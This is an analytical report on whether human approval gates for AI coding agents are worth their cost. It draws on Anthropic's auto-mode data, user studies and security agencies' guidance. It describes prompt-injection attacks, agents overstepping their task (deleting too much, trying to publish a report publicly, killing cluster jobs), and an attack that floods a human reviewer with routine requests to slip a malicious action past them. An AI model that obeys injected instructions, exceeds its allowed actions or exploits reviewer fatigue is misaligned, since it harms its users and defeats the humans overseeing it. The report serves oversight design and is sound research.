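# Do approval requirements for AI agents cost too much and drive users to less careful providers?

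## What a gate on agent autonomy is, and the case against it

An AI agent is an AI model that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as running code, editing files, sending email or spending money. Companies that sell agents often make them wait for permission before acting, and government security agencies recommend this. Critics say that permission requirements slow useful work, stop little harm, and send users to providers that require fewer approvals. Both sides tend to argue about "human oversight" in general, but the term covers several different arrangements, so this section starts with one ordinary session.

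Suppose a developer wants Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read a file, run the project's tests, and then send the finished code to the team's shared repository with `git push`. In the Manual setting, which Anthropic's documentation describes in *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads the file without asking. It then has to stop and get the developer's approval twice, once before running the tests and once before pushing the code.

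The scaffold, rather than the model, enforces the gate. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act (some companies call it a harness). Anthropic explains in its documentation on permissions that Claude Code enforces the rules, not the model. A developer's written instructions can change what the model attempts, but not what the program allows. The approval prompt therefore still appears when the model has misread its task or an attacker has tricked it.

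### Four kinds of gate

An autonomy gate is any condition that must hold before an agent may act, or use a tool, without a human. The Manual setting is a case of *action approval*, in which a person must accept each proposed action before it runs. (Claude Code exempts reading, on the reasonable view that looking at a file changes nothing.)

In *plan approval*, a person accepts or rejects a whole plan before work starts. Claude Code has a setting for this too, which lets the agent explore the code but blocks edits until the developer approves a plan. The developer can then judge the approach once instead of judging each command. People seem to treat the two kinds of request differently, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of single permission prompts. That gap alone doesn't show that plan approval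 is safer, because a user may reject a plan just for being clumsy.

An *automated reviewer* is a second model or classifier that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. For the developer's push, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a command that is routine for one destination can cause a leak at another. Codex, OpenAI's rival programming agent, similarly lets the customer choose whether approval requests go to the user or to a reviewer agent. One reason OpenAI gives on its alignment blog for using a separate agent is that training has optimised the main one to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

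*Access restriction* governs who may use a capability at all. It includes refusals by the model and programmes that open a capability only to verified users. In a March filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) gives the example of its web-browsing agent, which it first released to roughly a thousand subscribers and opened more widely after learning from their use. No access restriction blocks the developer's push. But if she asked the agent to break into someone else's server and it refused, she could not override the refusal by giving her approval.

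One session can combine these. The developer can leave the tests to the automated reviewer and add a rule that still forces a prompt before every `git push`. She can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach once it runs. A sandbox is more an alternative to a gate than a kind of gate. Anthropic notes in its filing that an agent can work more freely inside a tight perimeter, while a more open environment relies more on approval of each action.

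### Why anyone puts a gate there

A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but when an agent goes wrong, its action has usually already taken effect. An agent can go wrong by making a mistake or because somebody has hijacked it.

An agent can make errors without malfunctioning in the usual sense. In its NIST filing, Anthropic imagines a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user meant only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. It had permission to delete emails and was pursuing the goal it was given. In a similar real case that Anthropic describes, an agent working for Anthropic's own staff failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent tried to kill processes across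 about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The automated reviewer blocked both agents' actions. Anthropic chose these examples to advertise a feature, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

Attackers usually hijack agents through prompt injection. They hide instructions in a web page, document or tool output that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that AI developers support, calls this a "currently unsolved weakness" of language models. An attacker may not need to hide anything. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider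 asks it to apply the latest patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and cleaning up the logs destroys the evidence.

One precautionary argument is that noticing a mistake afterwards may be enough if someone can undo it, but otherwise a check is useful only before the agent acts. On this argument, until we know how often agents will make irreversible mistakes, a short delay is worth accepting to avoid a permanent loss. The agencies take roughly this view, advising organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

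The argument is a good one, but it only justifies a check before actions that are hard to reverse, not before the developer's test run, which she can repeat or discard at will. Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates, using Claude to do the classifying, that 0.8 percent of agents' tool calls through its public interface were irreversible. If that estimate is right, a person who approves every action gives almost all of her attention to things she could have fixed later.

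### Five claims inside one objection

The complaint that gates cost too much and drive people away contains at least five claims:

1. **Gates cost output.** Each stop takes a person's time, and the agent sits idle until she answers.
2. **Gates stop little harm.** The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a gate stops. Critics expect it to be low for human reviewers because of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate.
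3. **Users bypass gates.** Bypass means switching off or loosening a gate while staying with the same product.
4. **Some users leave for laxer providers.** Displacement is the movement of use to another provider or model because of a gate, and the displaced share is the fraction of use that moves. The new home may be a company with fewer safeguards, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control.
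5. **Competition then weakens the gates that remain.** Providers who lose customers over a requirement, or fear that they will, relax it.

None of these claims implies the next, though people tend to assert them together. A gate can take a lot of time and still stop many harmful actions. If a careful colleague spends ten minutes reviewing every push, the team loses that time but avoids leaking its secrets. People may leave on a gate that stops almost nothing, because a prompt that takes half a second to click through is not much of a nuisance. Bypass can be widespread while hardly anyone leaves for another provider. It may even keep users from leaving, since an irritated developer can change a setting in a moment, whereas moving to a rival means a new subscription and new habits. And users can leave without causing standards to fall, if they are few or if the customers who stay are paying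 partly for the safeguards.

There is also some tension between the claims. If a gate's catch rate is close to zero, a user who switches it off or moves away from it loses almost no protection. Bypass and displacement do serious damage only if the gate was doing some good, or if the user also loses other protections, such as the old provider's monitoring for misuse. So a critic who holds both that approval prompts are useless and that driving users away from them is dangerous has to attribute the danger to the loss of those other protections. That may well be correct, but it requires separate evidence that the alternatives users move to are riskier.

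Evidence about access restrictions does not automatically apply to action approval. An approval prompt delays something the user may do anyway, and she can end the delay by saying yes. After a refusal, she has to look elsewhere if she still wants the thing done. We should therefore expect refusals to displace more use per person affected, and a case of someone switching models after a refusal is weak evidence that she would have switched over a prompt. Action approval also mostly protects well-meaning people from their own agents, while access restrictions often target people who intend harm, so the consequences are different when those people move to another model. Similarly, we can learn little about access restrictions from high rates of bypass for approval prompts, because users can typically turn prompts off in a settings menu but cannot turn off a refusal.

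### Who holds which position

Much of the public argument took place in replies to a single request for comments on the security of AI agents, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued in January 2026. It drew over 80 substantive replies, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a round-up by the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

Anthropic's filing is the fullest statement of the objection. It warns that overly prescriptive approaches could lock in particular design patterns before anyone knows which work best, and could slow adoption of a technology that matters to the US economy. Anthropic argues that people who have to approve every action lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save, and could as easily have done the work without it. It adds that an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and that users then click through the prompts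 by habit. Anthropic also says that overly restrictive approaches risk ceding ground to "companies and countries less concerned with security".

Anthropic's filing makes the cost and fatigue claims, but it only hints that users would move to less careful providers and gives no evidence for this. The closest it comes to a mechanism involves a different rule, that agents identify themselves to websites. If websites' service providers block the agents that do, developers have a reason to disguise theirs. On competition, Anthropic argues the other way. It thinks market incentives are broadly aligned with better security because large enterprises and regulated industries demand guarantees before they buy. Anthropic would also keep action approval, which it calls an "important backstop", but it wants more weight on plan review, on models that ask when they are unsure, and on flags for irreversible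 steps.

A month earlier, Anthropic had made a narrower recommendation in its study of how people use agents. It argued that it was too early to mandate specific patterns of interaction, and that requiring approval for every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It said regulators should instead ask whether humans can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic based this on its finding that experienced users tend to move from approving individual actions to interrupting the agent when something looks wrong. Anthropic sells agents and gains when customers use them more, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also has data that outsiders lack. Anthropic also concedes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the pattern may not carry over to other fields.

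The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, also objects to requiring approval for every agent action. It argues that this would undermine the efficiency gains that agents exist to provide, and that government should define the safety outcomes it wants and leave the design to industry. But in the same filing, CCIA says human oversight "must be the fail-safe for consequential or irreversible actions", such as financial transfers and system changes. For highly autonomous systems, where real-time confirmation may be impractical, it would accept review after the fact together with a clear power to halt the agent.

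The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) often appears on the same side, and the Technology Policy Institute lists it among the groups that want voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance. But *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* does not discuss approval gates. It quotes a warning against a "rigid framework" and asks for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision. It also asks for an antitrust safe harbour, so that developers can cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution. The safe harbour is somewhat relevant to competition, because each firm would have less to fear from keeping a safeguard if rivals could lawfully agree to adopt it too.

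On the other side, several companies asked for more human oversight when the stakes are higher. The Technology Policy Institute names ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta, which all sell business software. Docusign gave the example of an agent renewing a million-dollar contract without any checkpoint.

The most detailed case for gates is in guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States (which contributed two), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates to 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to prevent high-impact actions without prior human approval. They want human checkpoints wherever an error could have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (data leaving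 the system) and the deletion of critical records. For moderate stakes they accept approval by several agents, but for high stakes they want a human as well. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is far more restrictive than any approval prompt. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and in August, after an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do.

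The two sides in these documents disagree less than the slogans suggest. None of the gate supporters quoted here asks for approval of every action, which is the rule that Anthropic and CCIA attack. Nearly everyone who addresses the question wants a human to check the most serious actions, and even Anthropic tells users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

They do disagree about who decides which actions are grave. The six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when human approval is necessary. Anthropic sees merit in leaving part of that decision to the model. It argues in its filing that a model that pauses when it is unsure can be a more effective check than a blanket prompt, because a fixed rule takes no account of the situation, though it acknowledges that the model may pause at the wrong moments. The developer's `git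 push` is a disputed case. It sends data out of the system, so it calls for a human checkpoint under the agencies' list, but Anthropic's default setting allows a push to a trusted repository once the classifier has passed it.

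## What approval requirements cost in time and output

When Claude Code stops before a `git push` to ask for permission, the developer loses time in three ways. She spends handling time reading and answering the request. If she was busy with something else, she then has to regain her concentration. The agent also sits idle from the moment it asks until she notices. Handling and lost concentration use up her attention, while idle time only delays the agent's work, which may matter very little to her if she has other things to do.

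Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent makes 40 requests in one session, and the developer takes 2 minutes to notice each one and 10 seconds to handle it. The requests add about 87 minutes to the session: 80 minutes before the developer notices them and just under 7 minutes of handling. Forty requests is plausible, since Anthropic writes that permission prompts present developers with "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day.

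She could notice every request immediately by watching the screen, but she would have to watch for as long as the agent runs. If the agent needs an hour for the work itself, she spends about 67 minutes watching. If she walks away, she spends only 7 minutes but gets the result 80 minutes later. Anthropic's complaint that approving every action uses up most of the time saved is right about a developer who watches, but much weaker for one who has other work to do.

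The number of requests also depends on how the user answers them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners. One had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. A refusal can therefore lead to more requests, each with its own wait.

### Why idle time grows as agents run longer

A longer run usually contains more approval requests, and the person takes longer to answer each one because she is more likely to have left her desk. The total delay is the number of requests multiplied by the average wait, so it grows for both reasons. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that launched its automated reviewer, acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away under the old default.

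Approval requirements hold up the most work when an agent runs overnight. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's blog, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. If it had stopped at 10:05 p.m. to ask for permission, he would have lost almost the whole night's work waiting on a question that takes ten seconds to answer.

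Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If that cut the 40 requests in the example to four or five, they would add about 10 minutes to the session instead of 87. This estimate likely overstates the time saved, because the ninefold figure is an average over all Claude Code use, and people who expect fewer interruptions may give the agent different work.

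Developers can reduce idle time by running several agents at once. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open. But if four sessions each made 40 requests, he would have 160 to answer, and the handling alone would take 27 minutes. He can often tolerate idle time, but he probably can't spare the attention that this many requests would need.

### Lost concentration, and stops that save time

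Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much an approval request disrupts concentration. The nearest evidence is a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 83 percent said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents said both.

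Self-reports like these deserve some suspicion. In an earlier trial that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, but they took 19 percent longer with the tools. Even if the ratings are accurate, turning off permission prompts would not remove the activities that respondents most often called demanding, which were reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete.

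An experiment could directly measure the time and output lost to approval requirements, and *Sidekick* (2026) collected roughly the right data. Its participants did spreadsheet and arithmetic tasks in eight-minute sessions, either by hand or alongside an agent that operates a computer. The study recorded their scores, their errors, how often they switched tasks and how many seconds they spent monitoring the agent per switch. However, it compares ways for an agent to communicate, so it cannot isolate the effect of requiring approval.

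Some stops save time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent said one reason they stepped in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 57 percent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. An agent that works for an hour on a wrong assumption wastes that hour and the time needed to undo the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. Every check takes time, but a late check leaves more work to redo, so the aim is to time the checks to minimise the total time spent. They compared checks during a task with a single check at the end, using a simulated agent with fixed speed and accuracy. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants preferred to check along the way.

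This gives only limited support to approval requirements, because a prompt asking whether the agent may run the tests gives the developer little reason to notice that the agent is fixing the wrong bug. Most of the saving comes from showing her what the agent is trying to do at a well-chosen moment, as plan approval does. Forty prompts about individual commands provide only a small part of it.

### The 25 percent figure

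In August 2026 Anthropic reported that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, users of auto mode (its automated reviewer) ship about 25 percent more pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague or a program normally checks before it enters the shared code. The figure does not by itself show that approval prompts reduce developers' output by a fifth, even though 100 is a fifth less than 125.

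The figure doesn't support that conclusion. Anthropic doesn't give its method, period or comparison group. More importantly, users chose the mode themselves, and developers who already hand large tasks to agents have the most to gain from fewer prompts. Those developers would probably ship more pull requests under any setting.

Two studies of AI coding tools indicate how large this kind of selection can be. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that early adopters at one software company were nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers before adoption. Their estimate of adoption's effect also varied considerably with the comparison they used. They estimated a 42 percent increase in pull requests in the simplest model, 22 percent when they compared developers within the same calendar month, and about 14 percent, only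 marginally significant, when they used only developers who had not yet adopted as controls.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, ran a more direct test by applying their method to people who took up Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. Months later, these developers were making about 23 percent more commits (saved batches of code changes) than matched developers who had been similarly active. Docker may make people more productive, and a second non-AI product, a paid GitHub subscription, showed no lasting effect. Still, the 23 percent is close to Anthropic's 25 percent, and Demirer and colleagues had at least tried to compare similar developers.

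Even a sound estimate would only count pull requests. A team can raise that count by splitting its work into smaller pieces, and a pull request may wait for weeks, be rejected or add something no customer wants.

To settle the matter, someone would have to assign developers at random to work with or without approval requests, and then compare the work they finish. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest ones measure something else:

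- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions under approval of every action, automated review, or rules they had written themselves. The automated reviewer let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the person, so it removed fewer than half of the interruptions. But everyone supervised the same day, so nobody could get more done under one arrangement than another.
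- *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) collected 960 approval decisions from 80 volunteers and included decision time among its measures. All of them worked with a gate, and only the information on the screen differed.
- Anthropic's own controlled study, with 1,053 paid testers, recorded whether they approved a dangerous command and not how much work they completed.

Anthropic could get better evidence without running an experiment. In August it made auto mode the default for Team customers but left it optional for Enterprise customers. A comparison of how pull requests changed in the two groups would be much less affected by which customers chose to use auto mode.

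### How much of a speed-up reaches the finished product

If a step takes a share *s* of the total time, removing it and changing nothing else leaves 1 − *s* of the original time, so the work goes at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That limit is 1.11 times if *s* is 10 percent and 2 times if *s* is 50 percent. An automated reviewer falls slightly short of the limit because it adds a little computing cost and delay of its own.

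How much time approval prompts take up depends heavily on how much concentration the developer loses at each interruption, which nobody has measured. If the developer in the 40-request example spends an hour per session instructing the agent and reading its code, the 400 seconds of handling requests are 10 percent of her time, and without the prompts she could complete at most 1.11 times as many sessions. If each interruption also loses her a minute of concentration, the prompts take up 44 percent of her time and the limit rises to 1.78.

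For a customer waiting for a new feature, the relevant time runs from the request to the release. If that is 40 working hours and includes one such session, the 87 minutes that the prompts added are under 4 percent of it. The prompts therefore hardly affect the delivery date, even though they more than doubled the length of the session.

Demirer and colleagues have data on how gains shrink from one stage of work to the next. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, and compared adopters of three generations of AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. Supervised agents write code while a developer monitors them and approves their changes. Unattended agents take a task and return a finished pull request. The table gives the percentage change that each generation added, 21 to 30 weeks after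 adoption.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Supervised agents | 741 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Unattended agents | 658 | 34 | 72 | 14 | not reported |

Added together, the three generations raise commits by about 180 percent and releases by about 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after launch did not.

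None of these figures measures the effect of approval prompts, and Demirer and colleagues do not observe which permission settings people used. Still, the table shows that the largest rise in commits came with supervised agents, so real-time supervision, at whatever level these developers practised it, did not cancel the gain. The 30 percent figure for releases comes entirely from autocomplete and supervised agents. Unattended agents cannot issue a release themselves, and the study does not estimate what they contribute to one. We therefore have no figure for finished software from unattended agents, the way of working that approval prompts obstruct most.

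The study may overstate the shrinkage. It covers public code and tools that people adopted by the end of 2025, and agents have improved since. A release may also contain more than it used to. But part of the shrinkage could be due to agents writing wordier code, in which case the early gains were smaller than they looked.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to later steps that still need people. They credit the economist Charles Jones with the formula 1/(1 − *s*) and derive a more general limit on the gain in output, (1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ − 1)). Here *s* is the weight of the earlier step in the next step's output, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. The two formulas are the same when σ is 0.5. The data fit a σ of 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for human effort. If *s* is 50 percent, even an unlimited supply of code can then multiply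 output by only 1.26, compared with 2 under Jones's formula.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. In their preferred, conservative estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Because the study had no random assignment, they are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

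Total volume at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging than comparable changes.

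So the company gained speed partly by loosening a second check, human review of code changes. This may have done little harm, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues note that such measures miss defects and incidents. If the company had required human review of nearly every change, much of the extra code would presumably have waited for a reviewer. A team that drops approval prompts but keeps careful code review should likewise expect the agent to finish sooner and its work to wait for review.

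Reviewing the finished code can't replace the approval prompt either. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in that code. A person can stop those actions only before they run, and the time this takes is worthwhile only if the person actually stops them.

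## How many dangerous actions human approval stops

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

That inference is weak because nearly all requests are harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 requests were dangerous, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.9 percent of the requests, which is more than real users approve.

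At a 97 percent approval rate, users refuse 300 of the 10,000 requests. Those 300 could include all 10 dangerous requests, plus 290 harmless ones that users disliked for some other reason, which would be a catch rate of 100 percent. They could also include no dangerous requests, which would be a catch rate of zero. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and a record of clicks doesn't contain that information.

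The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is also a poor measure of protection, because users may reject a plan that is merely clumsy. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54 percent of developers said they step in because the agent has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. The rejection rate is still evidence that users read what the agent shows them, since someone who clicked by reflex would approve plans too.

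### Anthropic's test with a planted command

To avoid the problem, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

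The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
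|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either a person or the automated reviewer refused would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone and 76 points more than a person alone.

People refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been hard for people to recognize as dangerous too. With only six refusals in that group, though, one or two unusual commands could account for the difference.

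The figure of 943 also depends on the two checks working independently and on either one being able to block a command. In a real product, a person who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may check it less carefully. Claude Code also sometimes asks the user to approve a command after it has been blocked, so the user can override the block. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, although they might have hesitated if they had known about the block.

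### Does the 13.6 percent figure carry over to real work?

Chance is not a serious worry here. With 1,053 decisions, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Other limits matter more:

- Anthropic sells the product, and it published the result in the post announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default.
- The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake may look harder. Against that, people who know they are under evaluation tend to be more careful than usual, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.
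- Anthropic used one set of commands, and its post doesn't list them. "Clearly dangerous" is its own description. People might readily refuse to wipe a disk and still approve an upload to an unfamiliar address.
- The study reports no rate of false alarms. An automated reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

On his weblog the next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the automated reviewer was a better solution than constant approval requests, but he noted that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. His doubts were mainly about a separate claim in Anthropic's post, that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a program that actually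 steals data. He wasn't sure how any version of the automated reviewer could stop that. A person would probably approve it too, because it would look like an ordinary setup step in the approval prompt.

No independent group has published a repeat of the planted-command test. The closest independent studies give very different catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the assigned task. Of the actions the task required, 94 percent went ahead, so these people were not refusing everything. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers with a conventional approval prompt refused 45 percent of unsafe requests.

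Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as dangerous. Yan's study tested seven unauthorised actions. Only 12 percent of participants refused a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79 percent refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling. A single catch rate averages over such differences. Reviewers may also disagree about which actions should count as dangerous, and someone who welcomes the call to the airport isn't obviously making a mistake by approving it.

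Dangerous requests were also far more common in these two studies than in Anthropic's. Seven of the 18 requests in Yan's study were unauthorised and half of those in the other study were malicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Participants in the two studies therefore soon had reason to be suspicious.

But people can miss danger even when it is frequent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and every task contained an attack. In one, participants had to pick the best job candidate, and a hidden note in a résumé had skewed the agent's ranking. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent of participants noticed anything odd. A warning beside each of the agent's replies raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted participants when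 the output looked suspicious raised it to 25 percent. Participants were reporting whether they had noticed something, not approving actions, so these percentages are not strictly catch rates.

In the studies with low figures, people were also busy with other work. Anthropic's testers were coding, and the participants in Li's study were trying to finish a task, so looking for danger was a distraction. In the two studies with higher figures, deciding on requests was the whole job. A developer who wants to get her code pushed is more like Anthropic's testers, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide for her, even though Anthropic has the greatest interest in the result.

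Technical expertise does not seem to help human reviewers. In Li's study, people with advanced technical skills noticed slightly less than others (6.8 against 9.6 percent with only the disclaimer). Li and colleagues call this a paradox, but the gap is so small that it shows only that the experts did no better.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64 percent said they often do so for at least one type. Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to say this as the rest (61 against 67 percent, a difference well within chance). Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to say it than those who had not (70 against 43 percent). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference persisted after Wu and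 colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were somewhat more careful with serious requests. Only 21 percent often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36 percent for access to the internet and outside services.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use, which avoids the artificial setting of the test. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

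Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Suppose both settings had the same total number of sessions, and each produced 63 with serious, unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Something like this could happen if automatic sessions run longer and so contain more that might trigger a flag. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it ran or flagged, so readers can't rule it out.

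Users had also chosen their own setting, as in Anthropic's comparison of pull requests, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or in how clearly they gave instructions. Even in sessions with manual approval, users may never have been shown the harmful action, because many had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. If that happened often, part of the 6.3 percent reflects those rules rather than the quality of human judgement.

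The comparison makes it less likely that people on real projects are so much more careful than paid testers that manual approval is far safer in practice. If they were, we would expect the gap to run the other way. But the comparison doesn't show how much safer the automated reviewer is, or how many dangerous requests real users refuse.

### How much of the problem is fatigue?

Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

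Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, however, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. An interface that eliminated fatigue and changed nothing else would presumably raise the catch rate to about 17 percent, which is poor for a safeguard.

It is also unclear whether tiredness caused the fall. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Trust is another possible cause. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied varied their scrutiny with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. A reviewer who has just seen 50 harmless requests has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Psychologists call a related pattern the cry-wolf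 effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones.

Field data on habituation come from code review, not from action approval. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. On average, reviewers approved 30.5 percent of pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.6 percent in the second. The reviewers may have grown lax, but the agents may also have improved, or people may have learned to ask for better work. The approval rate doesn't show which of these happened, and neither does Anthropic's 97 percent figure. The reviewers' written comments did not become less varied or less technical, which is some evidence that they were still reading the code.

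If attention does run out, then asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model to show how. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a person, whose reliability depends on how many requests she has already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

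Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already reviewed, C is her capacity, and r is the probability that she stops a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, she stops all dangerous actions at first, 60 percent after 45 requests, and 20 percent from 65 requests onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through when the threshold is high, because the guard lets them run without asking, or when it is low, because the person is worn out from reviewing harmless requests by the time a dangerous one arrives. Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64 percent of actions to the person and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, while asking about everything let 57 percent through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy asked about 72 percent of actions and let 22 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 percent when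 asking about everything.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that requires approval for 88 percent of routine actions sends the person 44 requests when the attacker adds 50 such actions. The attack then succeeds about 40 percent of the time. A guard that requires approval for 26 percent sends only 13 requests, well within the person's capacity, and the attack fails. If the attacker adds enough routine actions, the second guard fails too.

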